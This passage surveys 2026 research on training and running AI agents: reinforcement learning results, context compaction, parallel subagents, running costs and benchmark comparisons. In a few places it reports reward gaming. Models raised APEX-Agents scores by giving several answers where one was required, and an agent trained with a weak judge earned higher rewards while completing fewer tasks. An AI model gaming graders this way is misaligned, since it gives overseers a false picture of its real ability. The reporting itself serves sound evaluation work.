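Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported the January result in *Expert data drives model performance*. The company Applied Compute trained the model with a single pass through the tasks and no supervised fine-tuning. The score nearly doubled, but the trained model still passed fewer than 8% of the test's tasks.

*Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the February run, also by Applied Compute. The trained model ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for GLM-4.7. The two models used different harnesses, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

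Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) makes the September method public, including the training code and both models' weights. The 397B run used 20 GPU servers, 12 to generate attempts and eight to train. Mercor doesn't give a dollar cost, but Thomson Reuters does for its Thomson-1.0-Large. Its development work began with experiments on the same 397B model. The company estimates that the final three-week training run cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, and that the whole development, including staff and experts, cost about $40 million.

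In Mercor's experiments, repairing the harness also raised the untrained 35B model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%. The repairs included installing missing software and fixing a slideshow tool that returned nothing. Mercor estimates that one pass through the training tasks on the unrepaired harness would have produced about the same gain.

Attempts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, so tasks with long attempts dominated the training update when every token had equal weight. Giving each task equal weight instead raised the 35B model's score by 3.9 points. Telling the agent to finish when 20% of its context remained added 3.0 points, because fewer attempts ran out of context and scored zero.

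The 397B model's starting score seems reliable, because Artificial Analysis got a similar result on its own version of the test. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, lists that result as 15.3%, compared with Mercor's 16.11%.

A weakness in the grading may have inflated some of the gains. In July, Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores by giving several answers where the task called for one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rubrics checked only whether the right information was present. With a stricter grader, the pass rates of some older models fell by more than 20%. All the scores in the table come from the original test. If the training rubrics had the same weakness, reinforcement learning would have rewarded models for giving several answers.

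The trained 397B model is probably still far behind the best proprietary models. Mercor lists a pass rate of 82.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the revised test. The revision raised scores overall, so that figure is not directly comparable with the trained model's 27.29% on the original test.

### OpenWebRL, a 4B browser agent

Mercor started from models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small model that can read images. The agent sees a screenshot of a real website and can click, type, scroll and switch tabs. After each action, it also receives a short text report with details such as whether a new page opened.

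Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 412 successful attempts by a 235B model from the same family. They then trained it on about 2,200 tasks with a form of GRPO, using dynamic sampling to discard groups in which every attempt received the same reward. The main run of 90 rounds took about 300 hours of GPU time on NVIDIA B200s. A typical run also needed 43,200 judgments from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost about $545.50.

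The starting examples mattered most for hard tasks, where an untrained model rarely succeeds. On the hard part of Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points to the fine-tuned model's score but only 2.3 to the original model's. A model fine-tuned on 1,900 examples finished below the one fine-tuned on 412. The data company Surge AI also had to add supervised fine-tuning to a training run because its base model failed most tasks even with several attempts.

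The table compares the result with the proprietary systems that Yang and colleagues list. Each figure is the percentage of tasks completed, and the step limit is the maximum number of turns an agent could take. The paper also reports averages of 51.1% for GPT-5 and 51.4% for Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 30 steps.

| System | Step limit | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
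| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 30 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 30 | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 30 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (source of the examples) | 30 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini computer-use-preview | 100 | 88.6 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 90.6 | 57.7 | 49.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 55.3 | 61.9 |
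| o3 | 100 | 79.3 | 55.4 | 49.7 | 61.5 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 100 | 70.9 | 58.3 | 24.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 65.1 | 34.6 | 16.0 | 38.6 |

The 4B agent first learned by imitating a much larger model's attempts, then outperformed that model. Reinforcement learning contributed more of the gain than fine-tuning did. Among the proprietary systems, only Google's computer-use preview had a higher average than the 4B agent.

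OpenWebRL-4B matched the proprietary browser agents of 2025, not the best available when its paper appeared in June 2026. By then OpenAI had superseded GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, which the paper used for comparison. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) compared models with GPT-5.4 in April, and Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026), published on 22 June, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison also included Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper range, although Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro by February. The two computer-use models were previews from 2025, and the comparison included no Claude model.

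The proprietary scores come from two earlier papers, and live websites change, so the systems were not all tested under the same conditions. The difference is probably largest on WebVoyager, which dates from January 2024.

An 8B version averaged 68.7%, only 0.3 points more than the 4B version, although it had led by 4.7 points after fine-tuning. Both trained on the same 2,200 tasks, so the tasks may have limited the final score more than model size did.

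Yang and colleagues also removed most of the judging cost by training an 8B open-weight judge to imitate GPT-4.1. An agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3%. With an ordinary 8B model as the judge, the agent learned to earn higher rewards while completing fewer tasks.

### Where very small search agents stop improving

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues applied the Search-R1 approach to Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained the model on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and tested it on the same seven datasets as Search-R1. In the best of nine runs, the average exact-match rate rose from 0.092 to 0.352. Search-R1's 3B model had scored 0.325 in 2025, but it came from an older model family and was trained on different questions. A full run cost $120 to $140 in rented computing.

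The nine runs compared three rewards, with three runs each. An exact-match reward, the one Search-R1 used, did worst in all three comparisons at step 180:

| Reward | Average exact match at or before step 180 |
|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.271 |
| F1 (partial credit for shared words) | 0.305 |
| F1, with at least 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer | 0.307 |

Zero-variance groups are a likely reason. A very small model rarely gives an exactly correct answer, so all five attempts in a group often score zero, while partial credit still gives a near miss a higher score than a useless answer. Jayadas and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they did not record how often it happened. They found that the model trained on exact matches failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts at multi-hop questions, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the models trained with the two F1 rewards.

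With all three rewards, the share of exact matches during training peaked at 20% to 22%. Jayadas and colleagues attribute this limit to the size of the model and its training data. In the failed attempts they read, the most common problem, which none of the rewards fixed, was identifying the person or thing that links one fact to the next. In the viaduct question, this would mean working out which Ada Renwick designed the lighthouse.

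The model may not have reached its limit, because the best run's score on the test datasets was still rising when training ended after one pass through the questions. Coelho and colleagues provide further evidence that size matters. Late in their training, most of the questions sampled for the 1.7B model were still too hard for it, while almost half of those sampled for the 4B model were too easy.

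### What small specialised models give up

Coelho and colleagues' 4B agent answered 71.3% of questions correctly on the seven question-answering datasets, but only 24.8% on GAIA and 10.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Its only tool was search, and it trained on short factual questions in English. It scored 36.3% on WebWalkerQA, a web navigation test that includes other languages, barely more than the 1.7B version's 35.4%. Feng and colleagues' 27B agent gained 22 points on SkillsBench but only 9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 50.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.3%.

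Small models start with less general knowledge, and training on a few thousand tasks of one kind adds little to it, so these low scores don't mean that specialised training destroyed other skills. Larger models keep their general skills more easily. Robinson tested the GLM-4.7 model that Applied Compute had trained on Mercor's tasks and found no significant change on Humanity's Last Exam or GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The model's score on Toolathlon, which covers 604 tools, rose from 26.5% to 34.6%.

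Mercor also tested its September models in OpenCode, a harness not used in their training that offered only code and file tools. The models kept most of their gain on APEX-Agents, and their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 improved too. Test scripts grade Terminal-Bench, so the models could not have improved those scores by hedging their answers. The 35B model's gains carried over better than the 397B model's, probably because the smaller model had learned to rely on code instead of the special tools in Mercor's harness.

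A narrow model may be enough for a customer with one kind of work. After Applied Compute trained GLM-5.1 for the legal software company Harvey, the model met 91.3% of the rubric criteria on Harvey's own test, up from 85.3% and higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who also needs browsing and programming would have to run several specialized models or combine them, for example through on-policy distillation, and a 4B model may be too small to learn all of their skills.

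## Using fewer tokens and less time per task

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it on every task, so an agent that was cheap to train can still be expensive to use if it reads long histories, calls many tools or often fails. Besides choosing a smaller model or one with more efficient attention, developers can cut the number of tokens a task takes or have several agents work on it at once.

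### What a task costs

Four measures describe the cost of running an agent:

- Tokens per task counts what the model reads and writes in one attempt. Providers charge separate prices for new input, for cached input (text the model has already processed) and for output.
- Tool calls per task counts searches, commands and other requests. Some tools charge a fee, and most calls make the agent wait.
- Elapsed time is how long the user waits for the result.
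- Cost per solved task is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. It equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

A low token price does not guarantee a low cost per solved task, as two invented agents show:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $1 | $2 |
| Tokens per task | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
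| Tool calls per task, at 1 cent each | 50 | 20 |
| Cost per attempt | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per solved task | $4.00 | $1.50 |

Agent A's tokens are half the price, but it uses three times as many and fails more often. The calculation leaves out the time people spend finding and redoing failed work, which would make A look even worse.

Much of an agent's bill is for input, because the model receives the whole history again on every turn. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2.55 million tokens in total, although only 100,000 of them are new. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. At those prices, the input would cost $1.04 with perfect caching and $7.65 without caching.

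### Shortening the history

Context compaction shortens the history the model has to read. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) divides the methods into masking, summarising and trained compaction. Masking deletes text by a fixed rule, such as removing old tool results. Summarising replaces the history with a shorter account, and is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In trained compaction, the model is trained to compress its own history. For the viaduct question, a good summary would record that Ada Renwick the engineer came from Tarnholm and that the painter is someone else. The agent could then drop the pages about the lighthouse.

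Most harnesses start compaction when the history reaches a certain length. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found seven that work this way. Claude Code starts when the history comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit. Hermes starts when the history fills about half the context window. It keeps the first three messages and the most recent ones, and summarises the rest.

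Moonshot AI reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 with the full million-token window and no context management. The difference is about 10 of the 1,266 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The result is good evidence that compaction at 300,000 tokens did not noticeably harm K3 on this test. It doesn't show that compaction improves answers, saves money or works equally well at 30,000 tokens. Attempts that ended before the threshold never used compaction, and the two scores don't show how many there were. BrowseComp also favours compaction, because the agent needs only a few facts from the many pages it reads. The title of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests that other benchmarks share this problem. The paper also studies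 whether agents still follow the user's stated constraints, which a summary might omit.

Compaction makes a much larger difference when the agent would otherwise run out of context. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on an earlier Moonshot AI model with a 256,000-token window, gives a BrowseComp score of 60.6 without context management and 74.9 when the harness discarded the accumulated history and let the agent continue.

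Compaction may not reduce total token use, because it also lets an agent keep working. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), which tested small models with short context windows, each compaction cut the history from 24,700 tokens to 11,400 on average. But total token use stayed the same and model time rose by 14%, because agents kept working on tasks they would otherwise have abandoned. They solved enough of these tasks that the cost per solved task fell by 13%.

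Each compaction also requires the model to write a summary, which averaged 2,300 tokens in that study, and then process the rewritten history without the cache. At K3's launch prices, a compaction of that size would cost about 7 cents and save 0.4 cents on each later turn, so it would save money overall only after about 18 more turns.

Compaction can therefore increase costs on short tasks. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested context limits of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens on τ²-bench. With compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose from $49.60 to between $63.60 and $66.80, while its accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 3.3 points. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $80.00 without compaction and between $73.50 and $83.00 with it, and its accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points.

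A summary can also omit something the agent needs later. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested four models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a system that archives the content they remove. Depending on the model, at least 3.5% to 18.6% of compactions removed content that the model later retrieved.

### Harness-1: keeping records outside the context

Jiang and colleagues' Harness-1 keeps organised records of the search from the start, so there is less history to shorten. The agent, built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, decides what to search for, which documents to keep, which claims to check and when to stop. The harness stores the full text of every document it finds, a list of candidates, the results of earlier checks and a selection of up to 30 documents, each labelled by importance. On each turn, the model receives a compact version of these records along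 with its recent actions. It can reopen any stored document without repeating the search.

The harness also shortens search results to the four sentences that best match the query, and removes duplicates. It lists names and dates that occur in several documents, which helps the model find connections. If the name Tarnholm appeared both in a biography of Ada Renwick and on a page about viaducts, the list would show the link, so the model wouldn't have to reread either document.

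Jiang and colleagues designed the harness with training in mind. After the first successful search, it places the top eight results in the selection, and the model then improves on them. If the selection started empty, many attempts at hard questions would end with nothing selected, producing zero-variance groups. GPT-5.4 produced 899 example attempts in the same harness for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then used 3,453 questions about US company filings. Without the bonus for using a variety of tools, the model searched widely but neglected to select and check documents, and its recall levelled off at about 0.53 instead of 0.60.

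Recall here is the share of relevant documents that end up in the final selection. The table gives averages over eight search tests, calculated from Jiang and colleagues' results.

| Model | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 |
| Harness-1 (20B) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.65 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 0.62 |
| Context-1 (20B) | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 0.26 |

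The two proprietary models and Kimi K2.5 ran in the harness of Context-1, an earlier search agent. Jiang and colleagues found that switching to their own harness raised the same model's recall by about 4 points. That is more than Harness-1's lead over GPT-5.4, so the lead may come from the harness. The 11-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch is harder to explain that way, although that agent's harness was not designed to select documents.

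Jiang and colleagues also argue that the skills transfer well. Harness-1 beat Context-1 by 17.0 points on the four tests unrelated to Harness-1's training and by 7.9 on the four related ones. The pattern reverses when the baseline is Tongyi DeepResearch, which Harness-1 beat by about 6 points on the unrelated tests and 17 on the related ones.

The most informative experiment on token use replaced the four-sentence extracts with full passages. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, recall barely changed (0.585, against 0.584), so reading only the extracts caused no measurable loss in recall. Disabling all the harness's special features lowered recall to 0.513, though partly because the model had learned to rely on them. Harness-1 only finds documents, so the tokens and time needed for a complete answer also include those used by the model that reads them.

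### Parallel agents in Kimi K2.5

Some tasks consist of many separate searches. *Kimi K2.5* describes Agent Swarm, in which a coordinating model can divide such a task among subagents that work in parallel. Each subagent has its own context and returns only its findings, which keeps the coordinator's history short.

Training updates only the coordinator. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the coordinator treats their reports like tool results. Keeping the subagents fixed avoids a difficult credit assignment problem, since a final answer can be correct even when some subagents did poor work. The coordinator learns whether to split a task, how to divide it and when to start each part. The coordinator gets no instruction to use subagents during training, but many of the tasks are too large for one agent to finish within the limits.

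The reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The main part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. A coordinator that has never used subagents successfully may settle into doing everything alone, so r_parallel rewards it for creating them. That reward alone would encourage it to create dozens of subagents with pointless assignments, so r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on r_perf.

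The limit on an attempt's length also discourages needless splitting. It counts critical steps, which are the steps on the slowest path through the task:

critical steps = Σₜ (coordinator's steps in stage *t* + steps of the slowest subagent in stage *t*)

Suppose a task is to count the arches in the viaducts of 12 towns, and each town takes about eight steps. One agent would need about 96 steps. If the coordinator assigns one town to each of 12 subagents and the slowest takes 11 steps, the attempt has 13 critical steps, including one to assign the work and one to combine the answers. If one subagent gets ten of the towns, the attempt has about 82 critical steps, regardless of how many other subagents there are.

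On WideSearch, a test of collecting many pieces of information, *Kimi K2.5* reports that Agent Swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, saving the most time at the highest target scores. The final score also rose from 72.7 to 79.0. On BrowseComp, the score rose from 60.6 to 78.4, but simply discarding the history raised it to 74.9, so most of that gain did not require parallel agents.

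These speedups are reductions in elapsed time, while total computation can go up or down, depending on how independent the parts of the task are. In the viaduct example, the 12 subagents together still take about as many steps as one agent would. They may also repeat one another's searches, and each needs its own instructions. But each subagent has a shorter history, which reduces the input. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, one agent working for 96 steps receives 4.66 million input tokens in total, while 12 subagents working for eight steps each receive 0.43 million between them.

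Users can also pay for speed. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot AI sells a "Highspeed" version at twice the price for everything except cached input. Artificial Analysis gives both versions a score of 46 on its Intelligence Index, but lists 16.3 minutes per task for the Highspeed version and 38.6 for the standard one.

### Training models to reason for less time

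Output tokens are the most expensive kind, and reasoning models write many of them before acting. The simplest way to reduce them is to give no reward to answers that exceed a token budget. But the Kimi K2.5 paper reports that models trained under a strict budget learned to cut their reasoning short and then failed to use extra tokens on hard problems that needed them.

Their alternative, Toggle, switches between two kinds of training every few updates. In the first, a correct answer is rewarded only if it fits within a token budget, which the developers set for each problem from the lengths of earlier correct answers. The budget applies only when the model's average accuracy on the problem is above a threshold, so the model learns to be accurate before it learns to be brief. In the second kind of training, answers can use the full token limit. Toggle reduced the output of the earlier Kimi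 K2 Thinking by 25% to 30% on average, and *Kimi K2.5* describes the effect on performance as negligible. The model's reasoning also contained far fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations.

Kimi K3 lets the user choose an effort level. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of the technical report, Moonshot AI set a token budget for each training problem and gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded it. The company trained the version with the largest budget first, then gradually lowered the budget to produce versions that use fewer tokens.

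Lower effort reduces accuracy far more than Toggle did. The table gives results from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (September 2026), which used version 4.3 of the index, a combination of ten tests. Time per task is output tokens divided by output speed, so it excludes time spent waiting for tools.

| Model and effort | Index | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
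|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, max | 44 | 48,000 | 20.5 | $2.00 |
| Kimi K3, low | 30 | 12,000 | 5.6 | $1.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | 29,000 | 7.5 | $1.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 44 | 20,000 | 5.5 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 39 | 8,000 | 2.2 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 34 | 4,000 | 1.1 | $0.26 |

Switching K3 from max to low effort cut its output by 75% but its cost by only 43%, and the index score fell by 14 points. At $15 per million, 12,000 output tokens cost 18 cents, so most of the remaining $1.15 must be for input. Shorter reasoning does little to reduce input costs unless the agent also takes fewer turns or reads less.

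In the same table, K3's token prices were 25% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the two models cost almost the same per task at max effort. At the xhigh setting, Sol matched K3's best score for 59% of the cost and in about a quarter of the time.

### Measured running costs

The figures in the next table are averages per task from Artificial Analysis's tests on its Intelligence Index. The index changed between July and October 2026, so the figures for the two months are not comparable. K3's average cost per task rose from $0.94 in July to $2.00 in September, although its token prices did not change. The July figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The October figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro also comes from Artificial Analysis. The October figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from the ratio of 2.8 that 송 (2026) gives in an article for the Korean news site Wikitree.

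| Date | Model | Type | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | $0.04 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $0.32 |
| July | Kimi K3 | open-weight | $0.94 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | $1.04 |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | $1.80 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | $2.11 |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | proprietary | about $5.90 |

Cost per task varies more among open-weight models than between the most expensive of them and proprietary models. In July, K3 cost more than 20 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison points to an even cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which costs about $0.028 per task. Other open-weight models with similar or lower scores cost about ten times as much.

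OpenAI has also cut its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. When K3 appeared, The Decoder listed the model at $5 per million tokens of new input and $30 per million tokens of output, and by September the prices were $4 and $20. Moonshot AI priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3, at $2 and $10. K3.1 Pro still cost slightly more per task in October than K3 had in September, although it wrote fewer tokens across the whole index. The extra cost is therefore probably for input, either because the model took more turns or because the tests had changed.

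Capable agents can be slow on long office tasks. In July, K3 averaged 56.4 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, one of the tests in the index, which was about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5 took (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 averaged 83 turns and 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with 54 turns and 42,000 output tokens for the older Kimi K2.6. Across the whole index, however, K3 generated 21% fewer tokens than K2.6, so a model's efficiency on one kind of work does not reliably predict its efficiency on another.

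These figures can't be converted into a cost per solved task, because the index combines percentages with Elo ratings, but BrowseComp results can. Neurohive reports that K3 cost $2.03 per question in Moonshot AI's own tests, which is $2.23 per correct answer at its success rate of 91.2%. Neurohive puts the cost per question at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger saving than Artificial Analysis found on its broader set of tasks.

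All these costs depend on what providers charge. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware pay for that hardware even when it is idle, so their cost per task depends heavily on how many tasks they run.

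## Open-weight and proprietary scores on agent benchmarks

In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost about as much to run as GPT-5.6 Sol and had similar scores on most benchmarks. The table compares some of the results Moonshot AI published for K3 with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Figures are percentages, except for the Elo ratings in the last row.

| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who ran the test |
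|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | each model's developer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | Moonshot AI, Artificial Analysis and OpenAI, respectively |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | Moonshot AI for K3, the official leaderboard for the others |
| SWE-Marathon (very long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | Moonshot AI |
| PostTrainBench (improving a language model) | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | Moonshot AI |
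| OfficeQA Pro (questions about PDF files) | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | Moonshot AI |
| τ³-Banking | 33.4 | 26.8 | 33.0 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | Artificial Analysis |

The three models scored almost the same on web search and command-line work. A half-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is less than one of its 89 tasks. On BrowseComp, K3 narrowly led GPT-5.6 Sol when it used context compaction, but without it K3 scored 90.4, the same as Sol.

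K3 was further behind on DeepSWE, where it trailed Sol by 5.5 points, or about six of the 113 tasks. Each score has a standard error of up to 4 points, so chance could account for much of the gap. K3 also trailed Fable 5 by 7 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and by 8 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its screen.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026

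Three months later, Moonshot AI compared K3.1 Pro with newer rivals. The table below takes 11 rows from the comparison, which 问舟 (2026) printed in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. It includes two other open-weight models, GLM-5.3, from August, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which Brand and Lambert (2026) list among October's open releases in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. Artificial Analysis produced the two Elo ratings. Moonshot AI assembled the other rows from its own tests and others' published scores.

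| Test, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 92.1 | — | — | 90.8 | 91.5 | — |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 66.9 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 45.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 70.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
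| Agents' Last Exam (all tasks) | 43.2 | 37.7 | 26.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 | — |
| PostTrainBench v1.2 | 36.5 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 | 44.6 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 40.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (Elo) | 1846 | 1746 | 1650 | 1866 | 1573 | 1754 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (Elo) | 1678 | 1570 | 1507 | 1803 | 1569 | 1672 |

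K3.1 Pro again scored within one point of the best proprietary model on web search and general terminal work. On DeepSWE, both K3.1 Pro and the DeepSeek model scored higher than all three proprietary models. But K3.1 Pro was 33.5 points behind Opus 5.5 on Program Bench and 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science.

The two Terminal-Bench rows both cover command-line work, one with general tasks and the other with scientific ones. The three open-weight models scored 27 to 34 points lower on the scientific tasks than on the general ones. Fable 5.1 scored 18 points lower and Opus 5.5 only 3 lower, while Astra scored 10 higher. K3.1 Pro can evidently operate a terminal, so it probably did worse on the scientific tasks because it lacks scientific knowledge or struggles to apply familiar skills to less familiar problems.

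These October rivals may no longer be the best proprietary models. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on 4 December.

### Why two scores may not be comparable

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, points out that the harnesses and test conditions in Moonshot AI's October comparison differ between models, and sometimes within one row, so the comparison is not a single controlled trial.

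Changing the harness can shift a score by more than most of the gaps above. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites an early case in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model. K3 seems less sensitive to the harness. On Moonshot AI's internal Kimi Code Bench 2.0, it scored 72.9 in the company's own harness and 73.7 in Claude Code. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot AI ran K3 in its own harness but listed each rival's best score from any harness, which favoured the rivals.

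Reasoning effort and context handling also vary. Moonshot AI ran K3 at maximum effort throughout, but in July it quoted the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard, where Fable 5 had been tested one level lower, at "xhigh". Context handling barely affected K3 on BrowseComp but made a large difference to the older Kimi K2.5.

Some proprietary scores come from more than one model. When a request triggers a safety restriction, the provider may refuse it or pass it to a fallback model, usually a less capable one. In Moonshot AI's SWE-Marathon test, Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3's 7-point lead is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5's own ability, although it is a fair comparison of what customers receive. On the 80 tasks of Kimi Code Bench 2.0, Fable 5 had 13 fallbacks and one refusal, and GPT-5.6 Sol had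 ten refusals.

A benchmark can change greatly between versions. K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 13% on version 4.0, according to the Artificial Analysis results that Franzen lists. In Moonshot AI's July table, K3 scored 77.8 on ProgramBench, but in its October table the stronger K3.1 Pro scored 31.5 on "Program Bench". GLM's score also fell, from 63.7 for GLM-5.2 to 19.0 for GLM-5.3. The tasks or the scoring must have changed between the two tables, despite the nearly identical benchmark names.

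Different testers can report very different scores for the same model on benchmarks with the same name. Marie found that Anthropic published a score of 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, a test of work in business software, while Meta published 46.7%. Moonshot AI's July table lists a third score, 29.7%, from a public subset of 600 tasks. The highest score is more than twice the lowest, so a reader who took K3's score from one table and Sol's from another could conclude that either model is far ahead.

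Developers also copy scores from one another's announcements. The DeepSWE scores for Astra and Fable 5.1 in Moonshot AI's October table match the launch figures that Marie collected in September. Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published result under the same conditions, but a developer may try many configurations for its new model and then compare the best result with older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

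### Tests run by one organisation

An organisation that tests every model itself can at least apply the same rules to each. Artificial Analysis confirmed K3.1 Pro's strength at terminal work, measuring its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 67%, the highest at the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Moonshot AI had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, so Artificial Analysis still classed the model as proprietary, and its score is for the version Moonshot AI hosts.

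The same organisation's comparison with Opus 5.5 is mixed. K3.1 Pro led 73% to 70% on AutomationBench-AA and 31% to 26% on a test of reasoning about documents. Opus 5.5 led 61% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and 32% to 25% on CritPt, a physics test. Moonshot AI's own table puts K3.1 Pro ahead on Humanity's Last Exam with tools allowed. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Artificial Analysis runs the test without tools. If so, search makes up for some of the gaps in K3.1 Pro's knowledge.

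The gaps are much wider on the professional tests in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* series and on the company's related benchmarks. These are its results as of November 2026, in percent:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo L7 (senior engineers' decisions) | 16.7 | — | 9.4 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| DAYJOB: Finance | 17.0 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 42.5 | 37.3 | 30.5 |
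| DAYJOB: Healthcare | — | 6.0 | 4.4 | 48.3 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | — | 1.2 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GDP.xlsx (spreadsheet reasoning) | — | — | 21.4 | 30.3 | 22.9 | 38.3 |

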